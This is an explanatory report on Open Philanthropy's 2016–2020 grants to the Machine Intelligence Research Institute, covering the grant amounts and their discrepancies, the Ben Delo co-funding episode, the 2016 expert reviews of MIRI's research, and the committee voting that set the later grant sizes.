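# Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

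## The grants and how they were paid

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation, made four grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) between 2016 and 2020. All four were for general support, which meant MIRI could spend the money on any of its work. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which in those years did mathematical and computer science research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence safe. The first grant, in 2016, was $500,000. The 2019 grant was $2,652,500, and the 2020 grant was $7,703,750.

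Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the 2016 and 2017 grants, along with a frank assessment of MIRI's research. For 2019 and 2020, it referred readers back to those reasons and added that a committee had set the amounts. Its explanations got shorter as the grants got larger, leaving no ready explanation for why the funding grew. The size of the increase also has to be worked out, because public sources disagree about two of the four amounts and the grants overlap in time.

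### The two organisations

Open Philanthropy studies causes and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. At the time of the first grant, staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, ran Open Philanthropy jointly (MIRI 2016). ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer. Because of this joint arrangement, each grant has two public records, an Open Philanthropy page with the amount, date and reasons, and a shorter Good Ventures entry. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

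Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years it mainly wrote about the dangers of AI and ran a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year, so Open Philanthropy's first $500,000 equaled roughly a quarter of that.

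Most of the research followed an agenda that MIRI called Agent Foundations, which is about how an ideal reasoning agent should work and largely sets aside how to build one. One of its problems is logical uncertainty. A computer may have to act on a mathematical statement that would take too long to check, and the problem is to work out what probability it can reasonably give that statement. Another is how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own. Open Philanthropy called the agenda "highly theoretical" and found few people with the right background to judge it, since the work often fits no academic subfield.

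### The four grants

The amounts and award dates below come from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* pages, one for each grant. MIRI announced each grant to its supporters a month or two after the award.

| Award date | Amount | Period | MIRI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | one year | 6 September 2016 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | 8 November 2017 |
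| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | 1 April 2019, as $2,112,500 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | April 2020 |
| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and made the 2017 grant largely because an outside researcher had since reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably. MIRI described the 2016, 2017 and 2020 grants as its largest to date when it received each one, but the 2019 grant was not a record.

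Two smaller grants are easy to confuse with these four. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a retraining project, which offered stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into work on AI risk. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months. Open Philanthropy also sent $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project, for work on strategic questions about AI. It recorded that money as a grant to AI Impacts "via" MIRI, not as support for MIRI itself.

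### Two figures for 2019

On 1 April 2019, MIRI announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy now lists the amount as $2,652,500, with a note that it added funding in November 2019 and updated the figure. It doesn't give a reason there for the extra $540,000. The award date is still February 2019, so a reader who skips the note will think Open Philanthropy decided on the whole sum that month. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry also lists the full $2,652,500 under February 2019, without a note. Timelines still lists the original $2,112,500, which was correct until the November addition.

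No public source shows when Open Philanthropy paid the $540,000. That it did pay seems fairly safe. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a running list of donors, at one point credited Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050 in all. The four general-support grants and the retraining grant add up to $14,756,250, only $1,800 less. Without the addition the gap would be more than half a million dollars. (A later version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* has $15,925,143, so Open Philanthropy gave more after these grants.)

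The date of the payment that added to the 2019 grant is inferred. In April 2020 MIRI expected about $1.06 million from Open Philanthropy that year as the second half of the grant. Half of the original $2,112,500 is $1,056,250, whereas half of the enlarged grant would be $1,326,250. So MIRI was not counting the addition among the money due in 2020, and the simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy had already paid it in full, around the end of 2019. But MIRI may just have left it out of the sum. MIRI (2019) told a reader that December that its estimate of its reserves already included every grant it knew it would receive, which would cover the addition whether or not it had been paid. ProPublica's summary gives only yearly totals for Good Ventures, and the foundation's fiscal year ends in June, so payments in December 2019 and March 2020 would appear in the same filing.

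### What MIRI received each year

The amount Open Philanthropy paid in a given year, across all the grants then running, is a better guide to its level of support than the size of any one grant, because the grants cover different periods. A grant of $3,750,000 over three years provides less per year than one of $2,652,500 over two.

The 2017 grant was paid in three instalments of $1.25 million. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained this figure as half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend per year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI received the money before it was due to spend it. One instalment arrived in 2018, and in April 2019 MIRI was expecting the third later that year, so the first must have come in late 2017. The 2019 grant, as first announced, added $1,056,250 a year for 2019 and 2020. The 2020 grant covered 2020 and 2021.

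| Year | Payments from Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,250,000 (2017 grant) + $150,000 (retraining) | $1,400,000 |
| 2019 | $1,250,000 (2017 grant) + $1,056,250 (2019 grant) | $2,306,250 |
| 2020 and 2021, yearly average | ($7,703,750 + $1,056,250) / 2 | $4,380,000 |

These are MIRI's own totals, given more exactly than the $1.4 million, about $2.31 million and $4.38 million a year that it reported. The last figure is an average, and MIRI did not publish how the money would be divided between the two years. None of the rows include the $540,000 addition, and the size of the increase after 2019 depends on its missing date. If Open Philanthropy paid it in 2019, that year's total was $2,846,250 and the yearly average for 2020 and 2021 was 54% higher. If it paid in 2020, the average for those two years was $4.65 million, about twice the 2019 total.

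Part of the 2020 grant also replaced money that was running out. Open Philanthropy made the last payment of its 2017 grant in 2019. Without a new grant, its payments would have fallen from $2,306,250 in 2019 to $1,056,250 in 2020 and nothing in 2021. Keeping them at the 2019 level for those two years would have taken $3,556,250 of new money, or 46% of the 2020 grant. The other $4,147,500 was growth. If the 2019 level includes the $540,000, the share needed to keep payments steady rises to 60%. The 2020 grant of $7,703,750 was nearly three times the size of the 2019 grant, but yearly payments came closer to doubling, and perhaps grew by a good deal less.

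Open Philanthropy probably arrived at the odd amount of $7,703,750 by choosing a round two-year total and subtracting what it had already promised. The new grant and the $1,056,250 still due from the 2019 grant add up to exactly $8,760,000. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it would fit with the $540,000 no longer being owed by February 2020, since Open Philanthropy should have subtracted any sum it still owed.

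Growth in Good Ventures' overall giving may have contributed to the increase in MIRI's funding, but MIRI's share of that giving also grew. ProPublica's figures show that the foundation's charitable disbursements roughly doubled, from $76.6 million in the fiscal year of the first MIRI grant to $151.3 million in that of the 2020 grant. MIRI's support rose nearly ninefold, from $500,000 a year to $4.38 million.

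### Ben Delo's share of the 2020 grant

The 2020 grant also has two published sizes, but for a different reason. On 7 November 2019 Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky announced an agreement with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) wrote in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy would decide where it went within its "long-termist" grantmaking, which included work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy judged these grants by their effect on the long-run prospects of civilisation. Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advised Delo and later became Longview Philanthropy, had initiated the partnership. Karnofsky noted that Open Philanthropy had rarely worked so closely with any donor besides Tuna and Moskovitz.

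The award to MIRI came three months later. In announcing the grant in April 2020, MIRI told supporters that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and that the new partnership had made the other $1.46 million possible. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) thanked Open Philanthropy "in partnership with Ben Delo" for the whole grant.

On 1 October 2020, news broke that the US Department of Justice and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had filed charges against BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo. Wise (2020), in *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*, reported the news to the effective altruism community, in which Delo was a major donor. Open Philanthropy then ended the partnership. In an update at the top of its original announcement, it stated that it "has never received any funding from Ben Delo".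 It had expected his money and had told a few grantees that he was paying for part of their grants, but "all of the funds came from our main funders", whom it named as Moskovitz and Tuna. MIRI corrected its own announcements in less detail, writing that "other funders" had provided the money and that the size of the grant was unaffected.

The criminal case ended in 2022. Delo pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law against money laundering, and agreed to a $10 million fine. A court gave him 30 months' probation, as Blockworks' *BitMEX Co-Founder Delo Gets 30 Months Probation, Avoids Jail Time* reported. President Trump later pardoned him, according to LIMS's profile of him, *The British crypto billionaire funding free speech battles against the police*.

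This explains why Good Ventures lists the 2020 grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1,460,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure of $7,703,750. The entry still shows the split that Open Philanthropy had planned before the charges. Either Good Ventures never revised it or Moskovitz and Tuna paid the remainder by some other route; public records don't show which. MIRI seems to have received the full amount, since its donor list credits Open Philanthropy with a total too large for $1.46 million to be missing.

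It is harder to tell whether the prospect of Delo's money made the grant bigger. Open Philanthropy kept to the full amount after he dropped out, but it had chosen that amount while it still expected him to pay 19% of it. With the 2019 instalment included, the main funders' planned share was exactly $7.3 million over two years, and Delo's $1.46 million is exactly a fifth of that. Open Philanthropy could have added 20% to a grant it would have made anyway, or it could have fixed the total first and let Delo cover a sixth. Even if the $1.46 million would not have been granted without him, MIRI would still have received $3.65 million a year in 2020 and 2021, compared with $2.31 million in 2019 before the addition.

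## Expert reviews of MIRI's research in 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking with MIRI for years but still found its research hard to judge, so they organised a review of it before making the 2016 grant. Nick Beckstead, a program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy published its main conclusions because it expected other donors to be interested.

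### The five results and their reviewers

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to lean towards work by newer staff, to see what another hire might contribute. This also excluded older work that Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisors, might have helped to write. The sample therefore did not necessarily represent the best work of MIRI's most experienced staff.

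Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty. A paper on "inductive coherence" tried to make the probabilities of unchecked mathematical statements respect the logical relations between them, so that two incompatible claims can't both be rated likely. A paper on "unbounded delays" was about predicting the results of computations whose answers take longer and longer to arrive. The other two were an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" and a new result called logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection, meaning a program's reasoning about programs like itself.

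Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Beckstead wanted them to judge the quality, novelty and difficulty of the work, and what it added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing time. He left the question of AI risk to four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. He also asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to forecast the verdicts. Soares later published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), and they appear in the last column below.

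| Result | Outside reviews | Internal reviews | Forecast chance of a "good" outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 1 | 2 advisors | 10% |
| Optimal predictors | 2 | 2 advisors | 25% |
| Inductive coherence | 2 | 2 advisors | 20% |
| Unbounded delays | 2 | 2 advisors | 8% |
| Logical induction | none | Dewey and Christiano | none given |

Logical induction got no outside review because there was no paper to send and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano heard it presented in person instead. After all the reviews arrived, Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the advisors spent a day discussing them.

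### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They cover the three finished papers.

The reflection paper received the best reviews. It concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must do the same for its own successor, and so on. This is difficult because, by Gödel's theorems, a sufficiently general logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that gets around the obstacle for any fixed number of steps, though each further step requires a stronger assumption about very large infinite sets. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. But Fallenstein and Kumar had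 not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and both advisors doubted that the obstacle would matter for practical AI systems, which they did not expect to work by proving theorems. One advisor still thought the paper about as promising as other safety research, while the other called it less promising than usual.

Inductive coherence received worse reviews. One outside reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and that someone who had to act soon could not tell how far the current probability was from the final one. An advisor objected to the goal itself, arguing that a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe is little help in judging whether it is safe at any given moment, and that a system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure about them.

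The paper on unbounded delays got the harshest reviews. Neither reviewer thought its results were hard. One found gaps in the main proof, though probably fixable ones, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two".

Open Philanthropy described the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It considered the reflection paper a notable exception, and reviews of optimal predictors were very mixed. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do considerably better. The comparison covers only the work that MIRI submitted, not everything MIRI did.

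The advisors generally did not think that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its overall conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that versions of the research could be quite valuable if MIRI pursued them well. The review did not cover MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, on which MIRI had done very little work by then.

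### MIRI's response

MIRI disputed little of this. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with nearly all of the harsher review of the delays paper and accepted that the paper's main proof had been a bit lax. His co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

Soares responded that the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays mattered mainly as a pair. Each described one thing a good reasoner should do, but the simple methods for doing one conflicted with the simple methods for the other. Trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction, which MIRI considered a much more important result. Soares thought the dispute over relevance came from a deeper disagreement. He believed it would be very hard to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and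 he was more hopeful than the advisors that basic research could change what kind of AI was developed first.

MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. The review of the reflection paper doesn't fit this argument well, however. Soares had given the paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, yet its reviewer readily saw that the work was difficult. Soares had also suggested another paper, on a problem in game theory, and put its chance of a good review at 40% or more, but it was not among the five.

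### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected that amount mainly because of the doubts about Agent Foundations.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI at least some money. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Few other funders were likely to support such unusual work if it turned out to be valuable. A grant would probably increase the number of people working on AI safety and the variety of their approaches. There was also general agreement that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on value alignment, the problem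 of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Finally, MIRI's senior staff had put a great deal of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it fair to pay something for that time.

Much of this case was unrelated to the five results. Part of the reason for giving was to reward past work, and part was to allow for the possibility that the review was mistaken. Open Philanthropy also had concerns beyond the research. For example, it believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

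Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The amount was close to what it expected to give strong academic groups in the field, and it showed that Open Philanthropy saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. Because the amount was partly a signal, Open Philanthropy could later give more to send a different signal, even if its opinion of the research stayed the same.

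There was a strong chance of renewal after a year, and Open Philanthropy expected to reassess more thoroughly after two. It said that by then MIRI would probably need to show a stronger and more easily judged case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Any one of these could be enough, and the last is broad. Elsewhere in the same write-up, Open Philanthropy set a stricter test, saying renewal was unlikely after two or three years unless the case for the research itself had improved. It explained the 2019 grant by saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

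### Dewey's doubts

Open Philanthropy had promised to publish more about its reservations. Dewey gave the fullest account of them in an essay he posted in 2017, before the second grant. The essay expressed his own views, and colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of his draft. It was about "highly reliable agent design", the part of Agent Foundations that tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles.

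Dewey thought the best case for this work went roughly as follows. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to correct it once it is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, its designers will make mistakes, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic. Dewey accepted much of this argument but doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would supply the missing account.

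He knew of no complete theory of this sort that had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. His main example of a theory that hadn't was AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent. He also thought promising work would have won more support from AI researchers. MIRI's position outside academia and unfamiliar writing style might partly explain why its work hadn't, but the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had praised the paper about reflection. For these two reasons, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help researchers build safe AI, assuming little other safety research took place.

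However, Dewey thought some other research looked better. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which fitted the machine learning methods already in use. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after taking the alternatives into account.

Soares replied that small early decisions can do lasting damage. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He also argued that engineers can often use basic theory to see which tools suit a problem, as they have with probability theory in machine learning.

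Dewey thought 10% was high enough to justify some funding, particularly as few others would pay for the work. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing whether its approach was worthwhile, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Logical induction

By then the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016 was public. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in ordinary probability theory. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the rules of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The rules don't allow for someone who is unsure of the digit because they haven't done the calculation.

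Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. The prices change from day to day while a slow process produces proofs. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The traders may use any strategy computable in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computation doesn't become impractically long.

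This forces good judgement about, for example, the digits of pi. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out $1 about one time in ten, making an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this, so its price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Similar arguments show that its beliefs become logically consistent in the long run, and that it often learns patterns in which statements are true long before they are proved.

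The paper includes an algorithm that meets this standard, but only to prove that one exists. It uses computing time very inefficiently, and most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with poor limits on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". MIRI's *New paper* (2016) expressed more hope for the framework, including cautious optimism that it would help with decision theory and other problems in AI alignment.

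### The 2017 renewal

A machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, wrote the favourable review of logical induction that contributed to the 2017 grant. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field, was interested in AI safety, and was rated as outstanding by at least one of the foundation's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", but its advisors' views, on balance, still left it sceptical.

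It is reasonable to give a single review some weight here. A funder backing a small chance of a very large benefit doesn't need most experts to agree. One of the main problems in 2016 had also been that Open Philanthropy could not tell whether MIRI's work was technically good, and a strong researcher's enthusiasm bears directly on that. But Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it asked, and the number matters. If one qualified expert in ten would be enthusiastic whatever the merits of the work, a funder that asked ten would find at least one enthusiast about two times in three.

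The review also did much less to address doubts about relevance. The advisors had expected MIRI's work to be of no use to people building AI with deep learning, which can be true of a theory even if it is excellent mathematics. Dewey's 10% was arguably already a nontrivial chance, yet it had left him ambivalent about growth. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review. It was also relying on its earlier good opinion of MIRI's judgement, values and history.

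The other reason Open Philanthropy gave was that it had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

Open Philanthropy arrived at the amount, $1.25 million a year, from a new aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget, not from either of these reasons. The grant was not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had rejected a year earlier. The new amount implied a total budget of $2.5 million, up from about $2 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's old share of roughly a quarter would have been about $625,000 of the new budget, so most of the increase in 2017 came from covering a larger share of MIRI's costs, and only a little from MIRI's expected growth.

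Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of a grantee's funding, so that grantees would not depend on it too heavily. According to MIRI, the larger grant was conditional on other donors supplying the rest. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raise enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half. MIRI could now qualify for a larger grant by expanding and finding other donors, without first persuading the sceptical advisors.

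## The committee votes behind the 2019 and 2020 amounts

Open Philanthropy's pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants are only a few sentences long. On both, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the final figure came from "the aggregated judgments of our committee." On the 2019 page, it also listed some of MIRI's plans: alignment research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. It didn't mention anything MIRI had achieved since 2017, or explain why the committee arrived at these amounts.

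The reference to earlier write-ups is ambiguous, because Open Philanthropy had a higher opinion of MIRI's research in 2017 than in 2016. But it was still sceptical on balance in 2017, so "much as before" includes that scepticism whichever write-up it meant.

Open Philanthropy also used almost the same sentence for other grantees. One was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a central organisation in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. The wording appears in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* and on the page for CEA's January 2020 grants. Open Philanthropy also used it for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* reproduces it for Ought, an AI alignment grantee. For a later $7.5 million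 to CEA, Open Philanthropy changed only the ending, to "our committee reviewing the grant proposal". A stock sentence like this is weak evidence about MIRI, because whoever wrote the page could have used it even if several committee members had changed their minds.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to make "a more in-depth reassessment" of MIRI after two years, a few months before the 2019 grant. It doesn't seem to have published one, though it may have reassessed MIRI privately, perhaps as part of the committee's work. It had also planned to add the details of its technical evaluation to the 2016 page, but in April 2024 the page still had only the plan. Dewey's 2017 essay provides some of what is missing, but it came out long before the two years were up.

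### How the committee voted

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, describes the procedure. Open Philanthropy set up a small committee to decide the size of grants to several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, rather than rely on one program officer's recommendation. The members were staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations. Open Philanthropy didn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether Dewey, Christiano or anyone else from the 2016 review took part.

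The committee worked in four steps:

1. Members read materials that the grantees had submitted.
2. They met to discuss the grantees, including how much more money each could use.
3. Each member divided a fixed budget among the grantees, and could save part of it for later giving.
4. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' figures for each grantee to get the size of the grant.

Open Philanthropy hasn't published any of the votes, but an invented example shows how much one member could matter. Suppose five members vote to give MIRI $0, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million. The median, or middle vote, is $2 million, but the grant would be the average, $3 million, even though three of the five members voted for less. Without the $9 million vote, the average would be $1.5 million, so that one vote doubles the grant.

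Averaging has a practical advantage over taking the median with a fixed budget. Each member's figures, including any savings, add up to the whole budget, so the averages do too, but the medians may not. For example, if three members each gave everything to a different grantee, every grantee's median would be zero.

A drawback is that members can gain by exaggerating. Someone who wants MIRI to get $3 million, and expects the others to vote low, has a reason to vote for more than $3 million. On a committee of five, each extra dollar in one member's vote adds 20 cents to the grant. The fixed budget limits this, since the member must take that dollar from another grantee or from savings. There is no evidence that anyone voted this way.

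### Why Open Philanthropy tried averaging

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the experiment. As these grantees grew, it struggled to judge how much to give each one. It also struggled to understand their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It hoped that involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic and make each grantee accountable to more people.

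The committee departed partly from how Open Philanthropy preferred to work. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) had argued for finding people with good judgement and deferring to them. He thought this suited "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few very large successes. Combining many reviewers' opinions makes a funder less dependent on any one person, and he thought it could work very well for funders who want to minimise risk, such as government agencies. But he worried that it left less room for unusual, high-risk choices.

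Open Philanthropy set the amounts by averaging the votes of a small committee of people close to it, instead of looking for a majority or a consensus. If one of five members wanted to fund a grantee and the other four wanted to give it nothing, a majority vote would leave it with nothing, but averaging would give it a fifth of what its supporter proposed. This probably helped MIRI, whose research had a few strong admirers and many doubters.

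But the public no longer got a published argument for the amount that it could examine and dispute, like the one Open Philanthropy gave in 2016. An average of votes doesn't show the members' reasons. One member might have voted for MIRI because of its theory, another out of hope for its newer research, and another because of its early influence on the field. It's possible that nobody on the committee thought the final amount was right. Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews in 2016, and it could have done the same with the members' reasons or published the range of votes, but it didn't. Outsiders also had fewer named people to question, though grantees may have had more people to answer to.

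Open Philanthropy wrote that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had, and that it wasn't vetting them as thoroughly as it ideally would like to. This limits how far the 2020 grant can be read as an expert endorsement of MIRI. Open Philanthropy has not described any review before the 2020 grant comparable to the one in 2016, although the 2020 grant was more than fifteen times as large as the 2016 grant.

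The committee lasted until February 2022, when Open Philanthropy replaced it with two of its grantmaking teams. Open Philanthropy didn't report whether it thought the experiment had worked.

### Three ways of choosing an amount

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had used three different methods to set the size of its grants to MIRI, so the amounts don't reliably show how its opinion of MIRI changed.

| Grant | Basis for the amount | Average per year | What could raise it |
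|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A signal of Open Philanthropy's attitude | $500,000 | A better opinion of MIRI, or less worry about seeming to endorse it |
| 2017 | About half of MIRI's budget | $1,250,000 | A larger MIRI budget, with other donors paying their half |
| 2019 | Averaged votes | $1,326,250, on top of the 2017 grant | Higher votes for any reason, including a larger budget to divide |
| 2020 | Averaged votes | $3,851,875, on top of the 2019 grant | The same |

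Open Philanthropy may have kept its 2017 target of paying about half of MIRI's budget after it changed its method for setting grant amounts. When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it expected Open Philanthropy's payments to cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy still expected Ben Delo to provide a sixth of those payments, or about 10% of MIRI's budget, which left roughly 50% for Open Philanthropy's main funders.

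This could be a coincidence, as MIRI's 60% is a rounded figure and Open Philanthropy never connected the target with the committee. Or members may have kept the old target in mind when they voted.

### What could have caused the 2020 increase

MIRI's growth could explain the larger grants, since the committee discussed how much more money each grantee could use. The 2017 grant of $1.25 million a year implied a budget of $2.5 million a year. If $4.38 million a year was 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021, that budget was about $7.3 million a year. Half of that would be $3.65 million a year, so the grant could have nearly tripled without any change in Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research.

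However, if the committee was simply paying for MIRI's growth, it seems to have given more than MIRI expected. MIRI wrote that its new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand. The other two grants it announced at the time were $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what MIRI had predicted, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. So the surprise must have come mainly from Open Philanthropy's grant.

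The end of the 2017 grant is a better supported explanation for part of the 2020 award. Open Philanthropy said the 2019 grant "supplements" the 2017 grant, which MIRI was still receiving. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had paid out the last of the 2017 money, and roughly half of the new grant was needed just to keep yearly payments steady. This helps explain why the 2020 grant was so much larger than the 2019 one, but not why yearly payments rose.

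The committee might also have had more money to divide. A rough test is to compare MIRI with two other grantees, using 2019 amounts from Open Philanthropy's grants database and 2020 amounts from the individual grant pages.

| Grantee | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | $3,457,284 | −28% |
| CEA | $4,512,171 (two awards) | $4,146,795 (January) | −8% |
| MIRI | $2,652,500 | $7,703,750 | +190% |

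MIRI's share of the three organisations' combined total rose from 22% to 50%, so the committee did not simply divide a larger budget in the same proportions. The comparison is imperfect because the grants may cover different lengths of time and the committee also funded other organisations.

Open Philanthropy's general plans don't suggest a large expansion either. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky expected to avoid major growth in total giving. In May 2020, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* still described the aim as maintaining the current level. The agreement with Delo did commit about $5 million a year to work on the long-term future, so there may have been somewhat more money for grantees like MIRI, but that doesn't explain why the committee wanted so much of it to go to MIRI.

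The average may have risen because members had come to think better of MIRI, though the stock sentence about pros and cons is weak evidence against this. Or they may have thought no better of MIRI but seen that it now needed more money than the other grantees. The average could also have risen because someone who liked MIRI joined the committee or someone who didn't had left. The published amounts are consistent with all three explanations. Each member's votes in both rounds and the total budget would help distinguish them, but Open Philanthropy has released neither. Even the votes would not show whether a member gave more because of MIRI's research or because of its plans to hire.

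### Yudkowsky's claim about timelines and risk

Yudkowsky (2025), MIRI's co-founder, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would ruin humanity, and that these beliefs controlled where its money went. He cited two reports by its researchers. Ajeya Cotra's gave a median estimate of about 30 years until AI transformed the world. Joseph Carlsmith's, according to Yudkowsky, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had reached such a low figure by wrongly breaking the risk into many stages.

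Yudkowsky recalled that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the foundation's view, and that this sort of worldview would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He asked readers for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had held real power over large grants.

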